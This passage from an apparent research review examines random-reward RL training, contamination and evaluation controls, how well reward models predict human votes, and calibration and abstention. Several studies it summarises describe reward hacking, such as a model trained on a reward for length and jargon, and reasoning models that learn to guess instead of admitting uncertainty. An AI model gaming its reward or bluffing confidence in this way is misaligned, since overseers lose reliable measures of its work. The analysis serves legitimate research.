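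Yan and colleagues' method for identifying leaked questions is weak. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes that memorisation caused the improvement. They also treated MinervaMath as contaminated, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of its 272 questions in Wu and colleagues' test. The untrained model scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 questions, even though these were supposed to be questions it had got wrong, so many of those failures may have depended on the test settings.

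### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues explain the gains mainly by clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. The algorithm updates the policy several times on each batch of responses, and clipping limits how far these updates can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its starting value. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper limit of 1.02, while a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. With random rewards, the updates average to zero within the limits but push the probability back when it moves outside them. Rare tokens therefore lose increases in probability more easily than common ones, and the policy concentrates on what it already tends to do.

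Training that makes a model use one method more often raises accuracy only if that method works better than the ones it replaces. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses and made up the output, since it could not run the code. The responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Training on random rewards increased the share with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to 59.5%, which is about half the observed gain. OLMo2-7B and most of the Llama models wrote no code, so training had no such method to reinforce.

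The model's use of code also suggests it did more than recall answers, because its accuracy held up when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in the questions. Avoiding heavy repetition is another useful habit, and rewarding responses for that alone also improved Qwen2.5-Math models.

When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer helped on average, although accuracy still rose sharply in some runs. But when Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model for *Exploration vs Exploitation*, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculated that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens and that its typical effect was at least 17 times smaller than the main update's.

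The calculation is only weak evidence against the clipping explanation. With random rewards, the main update averages to zero and largely cancels out over time, while a small constant push accumulates. If each update had a random part of size 17 and a constant push of size 1, the accumulated push would overtake the accumulated random part after about 17² = 289 updates. The conflicting experiments are a bigger problem for the clipping explanation. The two groups used different prompts, which may account for the conflict, but a mechanism that depends on the prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

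### The strength of the model

Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most responses are already correct. If c of the G responses to a question are correct, correct grading gives them a combined advantage of c(G − c)/G before GRPO rescales the rewards. Random rewards give them a combined advantage of zero on average, and the damage is the difference, c(G − c)/G. For 16 responses, it is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct.

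The variance shrinks in the same way, which helps explain why stronger models train more smoothly. But the formula does not explain why they improve, because the damage always equals the entire advantage that correct grading would give. Correct responses therefore have an average advantage of zero, however strong the model is.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues show that the effect is not limited to Qwen. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before training became unstable. With clipping, it improved and training stayed stable. This is weak evidence against contamination because Chen and colleagues note that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

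Mao and colleagues avoided that problem by generating new arithmetic word problems. They trained versions of OLMo-2 7B saved at different stages of its development. In the version saved at the end of general pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3. In a version trained on another 5 billion tokens of selected, more task-focused text, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points on average, from 13.5%. The model could not have memorised these problems, but the extra text may have made it familiar with problems of this type.

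The gains varied widely. Four of the eight runs from that version ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and they account for the high average. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

Another of their experiments shows that the gains do not depend only on the share of correct responses. They trained the two versions on identical saved responses with identical random rewards. The later version gained 13.7 points on average from one set of responses, while the earlier version gained 2.9. From the other set, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6 points.

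Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Since there was nothing to solve, training could only have changed how readily the model used abilities it already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply have learned to generate answers more reliably.

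Memorised answers therefore probably explain part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but they cannot explain OLMo's gains on new problems. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Mao and colleagues see these gains as a sign of dormant ability. The two groups disagree partly about what counts as a capability. An experimenter can test whether a particular reward worked without settling this dispute, because a run with random rewards measures the gain that would have occurred without information from the answer key, whatever caused it.

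### Low starting scores

A gain can also look large because the test underestimated the untrained model. Shao and colleagues tried five prompts with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% with the default prompt and between 55.8% and 63.2% with three others. Putting a paragraph of Latin placeholder text before the question raised accuracy to 68.8%, a gain of 19.4 points over the default without any training.

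Training with the default prompt raised the model's accuracy to 70.8% with random rewards and 78.5% with correct rewards. The untrained model scored 68.8% with the best of five prompts, so the gains over that score are only 2.0 and 9.7 points, and the first is within sampling error. Choosing the best prompt on the test questions slightly overstates the untrained model's ability, but using the default prompt greatly understates it.

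Part of the problem is answer format. With the default prompt, the grading program could read the answer in only 78.9% of responses. If the other responses would have been right equally often, fixing the format would have raised accuracy from 49.4% to 0.494/0.789 = 62.6%, a gain of 13.2 points, close to the 13.8 points from rewarding the answer box alone. But format doesn't explain everything, because the prompt with the most readable answers, at 93.1%, had an accuracy of 61.6%, lower than the Latin text with 84.1% readable answers.

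Wu and colleagues found a related effect with the chat template, the markers that lay out a text as a conversation. Qwen's base models had not been trained on these markers and did much worse with them. Much of the apparent gain from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B was a return to the accuracy it already had without the template.

The grading code can change the size of such a gain. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes a rule in Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code for questions whose answer key is a letter from A to E. If the extracted answer isn't one of those letters, the code looks for one in the text. Code without this rule might reject such an answer until the model had learned the expected format in training, which would make the measured gain larger.

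Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, with official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that a model trained to improve its reasoning should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in the prompt, since those are easy to add.

### Sampling budgets and small tests

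The number of attempts affects measured accuracy even more than the prompt does. Suppose a model solves each question 15% of the time and its attempts are independent. With one attempt per question it scores 15%, but if a question counts as solved when any of eight attempts is right, it scores 1 − 0.85⁸, or 73%. Comparing one attempt before training with eight afterwards would show a 58-point gain even if training had not changed the model.

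Even when a model gets the same number of attempts per question before and after training, gains on different benchmarks may not be comparable. Yan and colleagues allowed one attempt per question on MATH-500, two on MinervaMath, four on LiveMathBench and eight on AIME. Training that only shortens responses can also raise accuracy, because a response that reaches the length limit before its final answer counts as wrong.

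New contests help avoid contamination, but most have few questions. On 30 questions, a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/30) = 0.091, or about 9 points. The largest gain on AIME 2025 from any reward other than the correct one was 4.5 points, which is between one and two questions.

Shao and colleagues averaged eight attempts per question on AIME, which removes only part of this uncertainty. If the model has a 50% chance of solving each question, averaging reduces the standard error from 9 points to about 3. If it always solves half of the questions and never solves the other half, the extra attempts add no information and the standard error stays at 9 points.

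Using the same questions before and after training helps because their difficulty cancels out, but then only the questions whose result changes are informative. If six answers change from wrong to right after training and three change from right to wrong, accuracy on a 30-question benchmark rises by 10 points. Even if changes in either direction were equally likely, at least six of the nine would be improvements about a quarter of the time.

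### Controls for a training experiment

These results suggest five controls for an experiment that credits a gain to a particular reward.

1. A random-reward arm, with the same questions, settings and number of steps. The result to report is the difference between the two arms, not the rise from the starting score. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines. If the reward also requires a certain answer format, another arm should reward the format alone.
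2. A second model family, with its own random-reward arm. The family name is not enough to predict the response to random rewards, since versions of OLMo-2 a few billion tokens apart differed greatly.
3. Questions newer than the model. Generated questions also work, but they usually cover a narrower range of skills. For older questions, the experimenter can test whether the model completes them from the first 60%, although failing to complete a question does not prove that the model never saw it.
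4. Equal budgets. All arms and the untrained model need the same number of attempts, length limit and grading code. The untrained model should also get the best available prompt, chosen on separate questions.
5. Several seeds, meaning repeated runs that differ only in their random choices. The experimenter should report the average over all of them. Choosing the best run by its test accuracy uses the answer key, even if training did not.

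The erratic OLMo results show why one run is not enough. If a method produces a large gain in half of its runs, single runs of two identical methods will differ greatly half the time. An experimenter who runs the random-reward arm three times still has a 12.5% chance of seeing no large gain and wrongly concluding that random rewards do nothing. With five runs, the chance falls to about 3%.

Each run by Shao and colleagues took about 24 hours on eight A100 processors. Two arms, two model families and five seeds make 20 runs, or 20 days on one such machine. Experimenters without that much compute can begin with the random-reward arm on a single model. If random rewards raise accuracy as much as the reward under test, further runs on that model and benchmark are unlikely to show that the reward caused the gain.

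## Correctness and human preference

The fifth premise is that correctness correlates with what people want. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this premise by training the same language model separately with reward models that differed in how well they recognised correct answers, then having people vote on the results. The paper measured the reward models with a set of tests called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Gui and colleagues later reused the graded answers from PPE to study best-of-N. The language models in the experiment are old, but few experiments connect correctness to human votes so directly.

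### Two tests for a reward model

PPE's correctness test uses 32 graded answers to each question from MATH, the ten-option MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval (instruction following). A reward model does well if it scores the correct answers above the wrong ones.

The preference test uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and choose between them. It measures how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response the visitor chose, leaving out ties.

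The correctness test uses correctness as a substitute for human preference. Frick and colleagues justify this by assuming that "expert humans would always prefer correct answers over incorrect ones", which they did not test. The assumption is plausible for arithmetic but less so for IFEval, where a single formatting mistake makes a helpful response count as wrong, while a dull response without mistakes counts as right.

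The test excluded questions that a model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, with exceptions for benchmarks with very few answer options. If every response is right or every response is wrong, the reward model has no correct and incorrect responses to tell apart. The lower limit is also meant to exclude lucky guesses, but it does this poorly for multiple choice. A model that guesses among ten options has about a 40% chance of getting at least four of 32 responses right, which is enough to keep the question. With four options, as in GPQA, the chance is about 97%. Some GPQA questions may therefore have remained in the test even though the correct responses were no better reasoned than the wrong ones. This could be one reason the nine reward models in the next experiment preferred the correct GPQA response only 53% to 59% of the time.

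### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

The nine reward models were recent and popular, with high scores on RewardBench, an older test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena. Each reward model scored all the responses, and for each prompt the researchers paired its highest-scoring response with another. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. This training is offline, meaning that the model learns from a fixed set of responses and doesn't generate new ones during training.

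Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the trained copies and three unaltered Llama models. The Arena score in the table summarises these votes. A model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

| Reward model used in training | Prefers the correct response, all five benchmarks | Same, MATH only | Agrees with Arena voters | Arena score of the trained model |
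|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-70B | 69% | 79% | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-8B | 62% | 71% | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 73% | 62.1% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 64% | 68% | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 61% | 71% | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 61% | 70% | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56% | 63% | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 70% | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 61% | 65% | 59.3% | 1172 |

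The Llama model scored 1178 without this training, and each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so five reward models improved it and four made no clear difference. The effects are modest, since a 44-point lead means the model in the top row would win about 56% of votes against the one in the bottom row.

Averaged over the five benchmarks, all the correctness metrics correlated well with the Arena results. The best predictors were pairwise accuracy, shown in the table, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well the scores separate correct responses from wrong ones. Metrics based on best-of-N, such as the accuracy at N = 32, predicted less well. Frick and colleagues suggest that these metrics matter less for offline training, which gives a model less opportunity to exploit a reward model's errors.

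Mathematics was the best single domain. Some later evidence suggests that people's votes on mathematics are also easier to predict. In *DualEval* (2026), a proprietary reward model picked the response that people preferred in 87.5% of comparisons on mathematics and 74.2% on general prompts, while a public one did so in 70.8% and 59.6%. This may be because voters agree more when an answer can be checked, but the mathematics figures come from only 120 comparisons.

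Overall, agreement with earlier voters predicted the new votes better than correctness did. The best correlation was 0.77, and it rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to the prompt categories where a reward model did worst. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one category.

Only agreement on individual comparisons predicted the later votes well. The researchers also used each reward model to rank the 20 language models in the preference data, but how closely this ranking matched the voters' had almost no correlation with the later votes. Skywork-Gemma-27B matched the voters' ranking best of the nine reward models (a rank correlation of 0.95), but it had the lowest agreement on individual comparisons, and the model trained with it was among the least popular. A reward model can evidently learn which language models people like without being able to tell which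 of two responses from the same model they prefer, which is what training requires.

### Reward models with conflicting scores

OffsetBias came second of the nine on correctness, largely because of programming, where it ranked the correct response higher 74% of the time. It came eighth on agreement with voters. The model trained with it finished fourth, well above the untrained Llama, so correctness predicted the result better than agreement with voters did.

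The two InternLM2 reward models are a counterexample. The larger was better on correctness, but the smaller agreed with voters slightly more often, and voters preferred the model trained with it by 31 points. Programming again determined the correctness ranking. The smaller reward model preferred the correct program only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing, but it did better than the larger one on MATH. Averaging over benchmarks can therefore hide the result that matters for a particular use.

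Nemotron, by far the largest of the reward models, finished ninth, which fits its low agreement with voters better than its average correctness score. Skywork-Llama ranked third on agreement with voters, but the model trained with it finished sixth, so agreement with past votes does not reliably predict final rank either.

### How much nine reward models can establish

The scores in the table correlate with the Arena score at about 0.6 for overall correctness, 0.71 for agreement with voters and 0.75 for correctness on MATH. These figures differ from the published ones partly because Frick and colleagues correlated rankings instead of scores. With only nine points, the 95% interval around 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, which is too wide to show which of the three measures best predicts the Arena score. The choice of metric matters just as much, since replacing pairwise accuracy with AUC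 on MATH lowers the correlation from 0.75 to 0.52.

Choosing nine strong reward models also made prediction harder. A very poor reward model would probably have produced an unpopular language model, so including a few would have raised the correlations for almost any sensible test.

All nine runs used the same 8-billion-parameter base model and the same offline method. In online training, the model writes new responses as it learns, so it has more opportunity to find responses that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model might need different strengths for online training.

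### Later tests of reward models

Among these top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to find the one good response among four, so guessing scores 25%. A separate set of questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, has several right answers. A reward model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

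The researchers used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from an 8-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH. The average result correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. *RM-Bench* (2024) had reported a similar relationship for programming and mathematics. This is much stronger evidence than nine reward models can give, but it concerns a different outcome, since nobody voted on the selected responses. Six of the seven benchmarks grade answers automatically, so the result mainly shows that a reward model that recognises good answers on one test also does so on others.

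The score was much less predictive of results in online training. Malik and colleagues used the PPO algorithm to train a model with each of 17 reward models. Very low scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good models. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they had been built from a different branch of the model family than the policy, a mismatch that testing the reward model alone cannot detect.

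*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the closest counterpart from that year, also used online training and studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within a percentage point of each other on three tests, including RewardBench 2 and the preference part of PPE. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, that model's average benchmark score kept improving with one and collapsed with the other. Across all the reward models studied, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy in choosing the right response and the quality of the model trained with it was only 0.22 to 0.38.

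The correlation rose above 0.92 when a choice counted only if the stated reasons were also sound. RRM-32B often chose the right response for a poor reason, such as the response's bullet points, and training may have amplified that preference. But the correlation comes from only a handful of reward models, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

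Lai and colleagues also report a case where accuracy and judged preference moved in opposite directions. After training with one of their reward models, the policy's score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses to difficult requests, doubled from 26.5 to 53.1. Its accuracy on the AIME 2025 contest fell from 67.6% to 58.3%, and its scores on AIME 2024, GPQA and a programming benchmark also fell. Whether an experimenter called this training harmful or successful would therefore have depended on whether they used accuracy or Arena-Hard as the true reward.

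### Comparing whole language models

Accuracy seems to be a better guide to preference when the language models being compared differ widely in ability. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, compared several benchmarks with the style-adjusted Chatbot Arena ranking of 23 models.

| Benchmark | How it grades responses | Rank correlation with Arena |
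|---|---|---|
| IFEval (lenient grading) | Program checks whether instructions were followed | 0.919 |
| Arena-Hard | Language model compares responses | 0.905 |
| MixEval | Comparison with reference answers | 0.816 |
| AlpacaEval | Language model compares responses | 0.761 |

IFEval correlated with human preference at least as strongly as the benchmarks that imitate human judges did, although it was designed only to test whether models follow precise instructions. MixEval is closer to the accuracy benchmarks used in alignment experiments, and its correlation was lower but still high.

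Much of this agreement comes from the wide range of models, whose Arena ranks ran from 10 to 119. Among the ten highest-ranked models, the correlation calculated from the published scores is only about 0.4 for IFEval and 0.5 for MixEval. Differences between methods applied to one model are more like the differences among these ten.

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared 160 benchmarks with the judgements of more than 2,000 paid annotators and found strong correlations for most, with safety among the exceptions. These results call for caution because the study covered only four models, Llama 2 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and two unrelated rankings of four models match exactly one time in 24.

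In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) had a language model rate the accuracy of both responses in 128,317 Arena comparisons. Voters valued accuracy most, which supports the premise that people prefer correct responses. How much it mattered varied widely with the prompt and the user.

Benchmark scores only partly predicted rated accuracy. Across 106 models, the correlation between a model's benchmark index and the average rated accuracy of its responses was 0.66. Only 9% of the variation in rated accuracy was between models, and the rest was between responses from the same model. Fradkin and colleagues also simulated choosing, for each user and prompt, the response that best suited that user's tastes. The chosen responses had a predicted win rate of 65% against those of the best single model, even though they came from models with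 a lower average benchmark score (63 versus 70).

### The effect of style on votes

Voters can reward presentation as well as substance. PPE includes a deliberately crude reward model that considers only length. It agreed with voters 59.8% of the time, more often than three of the nine serious reward models, but it preferred the correct response only 46% of the time. When voters chose the shorter response, it agreed with them only 6.1% of the time. A reward model can therefore score fairly well on agreement with voters without recognising good answers.

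To separate style from substance, Frick and colleagues recalculated the Arena scores to account for the effect of length and formatting on each vote. The correlation between past and new votes weakened slightly, while the correlation for correctness did not change. This suggests that correctness predicts the part of preference that depends less on style. But the shift is small. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation for agreement with voters falls from 0.71 to 0.66, a drop far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

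More recently, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from a French government website similar to Chatbot Arena. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in variety of vocabulary with 16.8% higher odds. In an otherwise even contest, these would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53% and 54% respectively. Small advantages add up for a model that always writes in a popular style, and adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 models by at least ten ranks.

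Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted and unadjusted rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured capability more accurately. A long answer may win because it is complete, and headings may make it easier to use. Removing the effect of length would then also remove some of the credit for quality.

### When the voters are wrong

Voters can also prefer the worse answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment on explanations meant to help people decide whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The researchers trained a model on 18,891 human preferences between such explanations. In 550 trials, participants preferred its explanations to those of an untrained model 62.2% of the time. Yet the trained model's explanations often pointed to signs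 of human authorship in texts that an AI had written, which could lead people to the wrong conclusion.

Uninformed voters can change the result of a vote if there are enough of them. Suppose one response is correct and the other is wrong but better presented. Voters who can check the answer choose the correct one, and the others choose the better-presented one 60% of the time. If a third of voters can check, the correct response wins with 60% of the votes. It loses whenever fewer than one voter in six can check. If only a tenth can, for example, it gets 46%.

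Voters can misjudge which answer is correct, particularly on hard questions, so disagreement between accuracy and votes isn't by itself evidence against accuracy. But voter error can't explain all of the disagreement. If two models are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other, exactly one of them is right on 18% of questions. On the other 82%, both responses get the same accuracy score, and a vote for the clearer of two correct explanations reflects a difference that accuracy doesn't measure.

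Experts could settle many of these cases. An experimenter could show them pairs of responses in which exactly one is correct, along with the answer key, and ask which response they would rather have received. If they nearly always chose the correct one, PPE's assumption would hold, and the original votes would be the worse measure for those pairs. If they often chose the incorrect one, accuracy would miss something informed people want.

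## What accuracy leaves out: uncertainty, safety and the user's intent

The fifth premise is that correctness correlates with what people want, and votes on pairs of responses test only part of it. Someone with a medical question may be better off with "I don't know" than with a wrong answer, and a request for help with a crime has no correct answer to grade. Anyone who treats accuracy as the true reward for alignment in general assumes that other aims, such as safety and admitting uncertainty, improve with accuracy or at least don't get worse.

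### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this holds whatever the model believes about the answer key. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the hardest level of MATH, give no credit for abstaining.

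Lucky guesses only shrink the measured difference between two models that guess equally often, but when one abstains and the other guesses, accuracy can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions, gets 57 right and says it doesn't know the other 40. Model B gives the same 60 answers, guesses at the rest and gets eight of those right. B has the higher accuracy, 65% to 57%, but it has given 35 wrong answers and A only three. A person who can't check the answers would usually be better off with A.

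The same thing can happen when accuracy is used only for measurement. Suppose a base policy abstains in 30% of its responses to a question and the reward model always scores those responses lowest. Best-of-8 then abstains only if all eight samples are abstentions, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. Accuracy can't fall as a result, because abstentions already scored zero.

A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing when confidence is low. If a wrong answer loses k points, a model with probability p of being correct scores p − k(1 − p) on average by answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). Setting k = t/(1 − t) therefore makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1, model A scores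 57 − 3 = 54 and model B scores 65 − 35 = 30.

The right confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which varies with the user and the task. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the threshold in the instructions for each question. Without it, either a model that often abstains or one that rarely does can score higher, depending on a penalty missing from the instructions. They also suggest adding the penalty to established benchmarks instead of building new tests for false statements, because developers would still optimise for the established ones. Their rule treats all wrong answers as equally bad and gives no credit for a partly hedged answer.

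### How training on correctness affects abstention

RLVR with right-or-wrong grading gives a model no incentive to abstain either. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured the effect on mathematics problems that lack the information needed to solve them. Every prompt told the model to put "I don't know" in the answer box if it didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so on 30% of the unanswerable problems in one test set before training, and on 8% after reinforcement learning on ordinary competition problems.

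They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. Abstention on the same test rose to 85%. Accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at 72%, while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%. The 10% mixture had little effect on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which needed 30% unanswerable problems.

After training only on mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model also abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. However, all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so the model may have abstained on factual questions in general. o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions of the training problems, and about 13% of a hand-checked sample were faulty, so training also sometimes rewarded the model for abstaining on problems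 it could have solved.

Honesty about uncertainty also involves calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that is always 90% confident but right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

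*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning training on factual questions. Accuracy and calibration error in the table cover only the questions that all the models compared at a given scale attempted, and the three pairs answered different sets of questions.

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
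|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| RL-Reasoning-14B | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| RL-Reasoning-32B | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

All three reasoning models attempted far more questions. Calibration got worse for the 14-billion-parameter model, barely changed for the 32-billion-parameter model and improved for DeepSeek. Reinforcement learning is not the only possible cause of the fall in abstention, because two Qwen models trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions skipped almost as few questions (102 and 76).

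### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A model can also learn to state how confident it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues had a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and used the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

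p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The best confidence to state is therefore q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples.

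| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other benchmarks | Calibration error on those six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training on correctness alone lowered calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model was right more often. The 0.37 equals the model's error rate, which is the calibration error of a model that always states full confidence. The 0.46 on the other benchmarks also equals the error rate there. The model's stated confidence therefore carried almost no information about which answers were right.

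Adding the Brier score to the reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. On mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy stayed almost the same (72.7% instead of 72.9%). An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would have seen no benefit in either case. Prompting reduced calibration error much less than changing the reward did. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. Outside the training domain, even the model trained with the Brier score was often overconfident.

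Calibration can't replace accuracy as the reward. If the reward is the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns the maximum. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy fell from 9.3% to 0% whether it was trained on the Brier score alone or a logarithmic score alone, while its calibration errors were only 0.055 and 0.005, respectively.

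Even when combined with a reward for correctness, the logarithmic score can favor deliberately wrong answers on hard questions. The expected reward for a calibrated answer is then p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, which is higher. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty never exceeds the one point that a right answer earns.

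Other researchers have trained models to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives partial credit for "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns nothing, a credit of r makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being correct is above r. Moderate credits reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty for wrong answers teaches only one confidence threshold. The earlier method TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for every penalty. The paper's own method supports different confidence targets and largely preserved the models' general abilities.

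### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

A badly chosen reward can also produce too few answers. For *Better Call Reward* (2026), Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward that ignored whether the answer was right. The reward was a weighted sum of standardised counts of legal citations (weight 1), legal jargon (0.7) and words (0.3). The prompt told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

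Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% before training to 7.2% after, almost entirely because the share of responses with a readable answer dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. Of the roughly 35 responses that still had a readable answer, 65.7% were right, compared with 55.6% before training, but the sample is too small to establish an improvement.

Sahoo and Shenk describe this as strategic abstention, but the model may never have learned to withhold an answer. Responses could be at most 256 tokens, and the reward for length kept rising beyond that limit. During training, the average response grew from 136 tokens to about 250. Because the answer came last, the limit may have cut it off. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show whether this happened. The experiment also had only one training run.

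Accuracy was useful here because it exposed a failure that the training reward concealed, but it could not distinguish missing answers from wrong ones. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the average score fell only from 0.10 to about 0.035, because the untrained model was hardly better than a coin toss and most of its answers added little to the score.

### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

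Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that a high correlation between accuracy and safety scores is often a reason to doubt the safety benchmark, rather than a justification for using accuracy to measure safety. They combined results on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and MATH, into a single capability score that explained about 71% of the variation between chat models. They then correlated the models' rankings on this score with their rankings on each safety benchmark. In the table, a higher safety score always means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on safety.

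| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Helpfulness in conversation | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
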